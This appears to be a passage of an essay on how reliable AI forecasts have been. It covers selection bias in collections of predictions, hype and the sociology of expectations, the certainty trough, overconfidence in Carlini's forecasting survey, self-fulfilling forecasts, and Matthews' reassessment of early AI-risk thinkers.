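| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group made few predictions, but the differences between groups are large. AGI researchers' predictions are much like those of futurists, while people outside all three fields expect AI much later. The correction removes a reason to think expertise is useless, but it doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, since human-level AI has not arrived and their dates can't be scored against it. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding in 2026, ten years after Grace's correction, as evidence that forecasts of AGI are hard to trust.

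### Who is in the collection, and who joins the field

Most of the predictions also came from just three sources, and regrouping them can't fix that weakness. The sources, which Muehlhauser identified, supplied 46 of the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s, who had met on mailing lists, and 23 from the interviews.

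The people who searched for the forecasts worked for MIRI. One of its founders, Yudkowsky, belonged to that circle of futurists, and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts. The collection also has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Most researchers seem to have stopped making public predictions after the early ones failed, so the collection offers little evidence of what they believed in those years. The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years ahead may be largely a habit of a few connected circles. Armstrong's regrouping supports this, because the cluster is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists.

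People who expect AI soon also have more reason to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that this moves the median forecast in the most optimistic fields about two decades earlier. It guessed that relying on public statements, which tend to favour early dates, has an effect of less than a decade. The gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers fits these rough guesses, but it would also appear if AGI researchers understood the subject better.

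The surveys are evidence against selection as the main explanation. If machine learning had mostly attracted optimists, its researchers should have overestimated its progress. They were about right on average in 2016, and later greatly underestimated progress in language and mathematics.

### Promises, money and people

Sociologists have studied what promises do before anyone can tell whether they will come true. An article that helped found this field, the sociology of expectations, called expectations "performative" because they attract the allies that a new technology needs (quoted in Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises*, 2017). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the idea to essays about AGI by people at the frontier of its development. A promise can bring in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to arrive.

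*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examines a case from medicine, the transplanting of pig organs into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Interviewed years later, surgeons, researchers and a regulator recalled that doctors had thought only one kind of organ rejection was left to overcome, but then encountered others. A biotechnology researcher blamed people looking for money and said "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael add that entrepreneurs gain as soon as their company's share price rises, while investors, patients and the public usually suffer if the technology later fails.

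AI researchers have admitted to similar pressure. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many said they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also complained that hype could harm their research, and Galanos blames much of the hype on well-known people who were not AI specialists. Patrick Winston of MIT described the pressure to exaggerate in an earlier period. He told *Fortune* in 1982, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes, that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

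This account fits the car companies, the Navy's presentation of the perceptron in 1958 and the heads of today's AI companies. It fits Turing poorly because he was not trying to raise money, although his friend Gandy did call his paper propaganda. It doesn't explain the survey respondents' predictions, because anonymous answers can't attract investment. We also can't infer from a motive to exaggerate how much someone exaggerated. Company leaders had more to gain than any other group in Todd's comparison, yet they overestimated progress only slightly.

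Predictions about AGI are more often vague about the event than about the date. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all given dates, some only months away, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" among many others. But people can still argue about whether AI agents had joined the workforce by the end of 2025. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises about AGI differ from ordinary hype because they stretch into an undefined future, so investors can stay excited for a long time without anyone having to deliver. That fairly describes talk about humanity conquering the universe, but it doesn't fit forecasts with dates.

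### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied how engineers developed nuclear missile guidance systems, had a different view: in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), he wrote that trust in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. *Exploiting Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Policymaking* (Sharif, 2013) describes the three groups involved. The people who produce a technical result have doubts because they know how uncertain the measurements and calculations were. The people who use the result tend to accept it as fact. Those who oppose the way it is used have the most doubts. The trough is named for the dip in a graph of uncertainty where the users are.

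Rosenblatt fits this pattern fairly well, since he was much more careful in his technical papers than the Navy was with the press. So do the car executives, most of whom relied on their engineers' results. Dreyfus and Lighthill, who doubted AI but were very confident in their own conclusions, belong with the opponents.

Simon and Newell are a serious problem for the theory, because they had helped to write the Logic Theorist and were more confident than almost anyone. Brown and Michael deal with such cases by giving scientists two roles. A scientist looking for investors is *using* research results, even their own, and so speaks with a user's certainty. That is believable for a researcher who has just founded a company. But if every confident scientist counts as a user, no example could contradict the theory.

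Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, suggests another possibility, that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the flaws in their models. That seems closer to what happened with Simon and Newell, because an outsider, Dreyfus, had to point out how little their chess program had improved.

The theory is also about confidence in things that already exist. A missile engineer has test results and knows their flaws, but nobody has test results for a machine that hasn't been built. People who have doubts can also be wrong. The researchers who thought in 2024 that a Millennium Prize problem would remain unsolved for thirty years were close to the work and full of doubt, and they were badly wrong.

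### What critics gain

Critics can also benefit from sounding certain, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Marcus hedged the main claim of his 2022 essay, but people remember its title, which said flatly that deep learning was hitting a wall. Some critics also compete with the people they criticise, as Minsky and Papert did with Rosenblatt. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models, but he was already predicting their disappearance two years before he left Meta, so the company can't be the source of his opinion.

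A sceptic's forecast can also affect the outcome. In a study by Brown and Michael, a biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would run into the same "brick walls" as pig organs. Brown and Michael point out that such a warning makes it harder for stem cell researchers to win supporters, just as a promise makes it easier. A transplant surgeon who had also lived through the disappointment with pig organs thought stem cells would be different, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "unnatural".

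Vague wording protects people on both sides from being proved wrong. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people will say AI can never reason, but won't name a test it will never pass. Others say AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, but don't predict that it will pass a particular university's qualifying exam. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* begins with the same complaint, that bold claims and counterclaims about AI rarely lead to precise forecasts.

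### Ninety per cent sure

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tried to address this in November 2024 by putting about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 on his website. For half of them, readers gave the probability of an event. For the rest, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. Readers could stay anonymous and could ask for a yearly email reminding them of their answers.

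One question asked respondents to give a range for the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) plotted the ranges and found that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the respondents had to be wrong, although each had allowed for only a 10% chance of that. Any respondent could have avoided this by answering "between 0% and 100%". So few ranges overlapped that some respondents must have been sure that AI would come near the top while others were equally sure that it would not.

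Carlini found ranges that were too narrow throughout the survey. A few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025. Others thought AI would do worse than half of the human participants in the programming contest, which was probably already false when they answered. Carlini thinks they may have last tried a language model in early 2023, when that opinion would have been reasonable.

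The respondents were readers of one person's website, and Carlini had not yet scored their answers. But so many conflicting ranges can't all deserve 90% confidence, whatever the right answers are. The result is also evidence against the idea that rewards alone explain overconfidence. These people had no investors to impress and no audience unless they gave their names, yet they were overconfident whether they expected mass unemployment or thought AI was a fad. Money and fame probably affect which confident people we hear from more than they affect how many there are.

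### Whether forecasts change what they predict

Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the clearest example of a forecast that helped itself come true. It began as an observation, but Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's later remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. The American industry used the law as a baseline for its plans. So when Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power, he relied on a trend that thousands of engineers were working to maintain.

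Something similar may be happening with language models. Forecasts of AGI attract money, which companies spend on computing, and larger training runs have improved the models fairly predictably. Legg had expected human-level AI by about 2028 for years before he helped to found DeepMind, and this expectation probably influenced his decision. Some company forecasts are targets. Altman's forecast of an AI research intern, for example, was a goal for OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI decided when they had met it.

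But money can't make every promise come true. Drug companies paid for research on pig organs, but the human immune system still rejected them. Car companies spent heavily on robotaxis and missed their dates anyway. Neither Japan's Fifth Generation project nor Cyc produced the intelligent machines its planners wanted. A forecast seems to help most in bringing about what it predicts when the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call grind.

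Forecasts can also affect whether they come true. *AI 2027* made its latest dates conditional on companies and governments not deliberately slowing down. If governments believed the forecast and slowed AI down, the dates would turn out wrong partly because of the forecast itself. Pessimism can help bring about what it predicts, as it did when British research on AI shrank after Lighthill's report. In both cases, simply comparing the forecast with the outcome would misrepresent how good the forecaster's reasoning was.

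### The people dismissed in 2015

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews argues that people many had dismissed as alarmists or enthusiasts understood AI better than their critics did. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article worrying that a technology that did not exist was distracting a useful movement.

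Eleven years later, Matthews thinks he was clearly wrong. One of the people he met there, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Amanda Askell, shapes the personality of its Claude models. In 2015, Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, universities, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now believes those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had less reason to try.

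Matthews also points to more recent forecasts from the same circles. Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were very accurate about 2025, except that they greatly underestimated what AI companies would earn. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion. These forecasts are better evidence than the careers of people at a conference because they can be checked against numbers.

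But Matthews chose his examples after he knew how things had turned out. Suppose that twenty small groups each devote themselves to a different neglected technology, and that each has a 10% chance of being right about it. The chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%,$$

and the lucky group will look far-sighted even if its members have no special skill. Matthews also works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, so he has some reason to think well of these people. He is open about this, and about having been on the other side.

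He himself cites the Extropians as a counterexample, because he thinks their speculation about future technology shows such thinking going badly wrong. But the Extropians overlapped with the AI forecasters. The futurists who supplied 18 of the forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection gathered partly on the Extropians' mailing list, and Yudkowsky was an active member. Whether "the AI people" have a good record therefore depends on whether the same circles' predictions about everything else count too.

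Matthews praises them for being open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and change a great deal, and on that they did much better than he did. It doesn't follow that they were right about how to build AI or make it safe, and they disagreed with one another about both. MIRI, for example, took the danger seriously long before most people did, but spent years on a mathematical theory that it later said had come too slowly to help.
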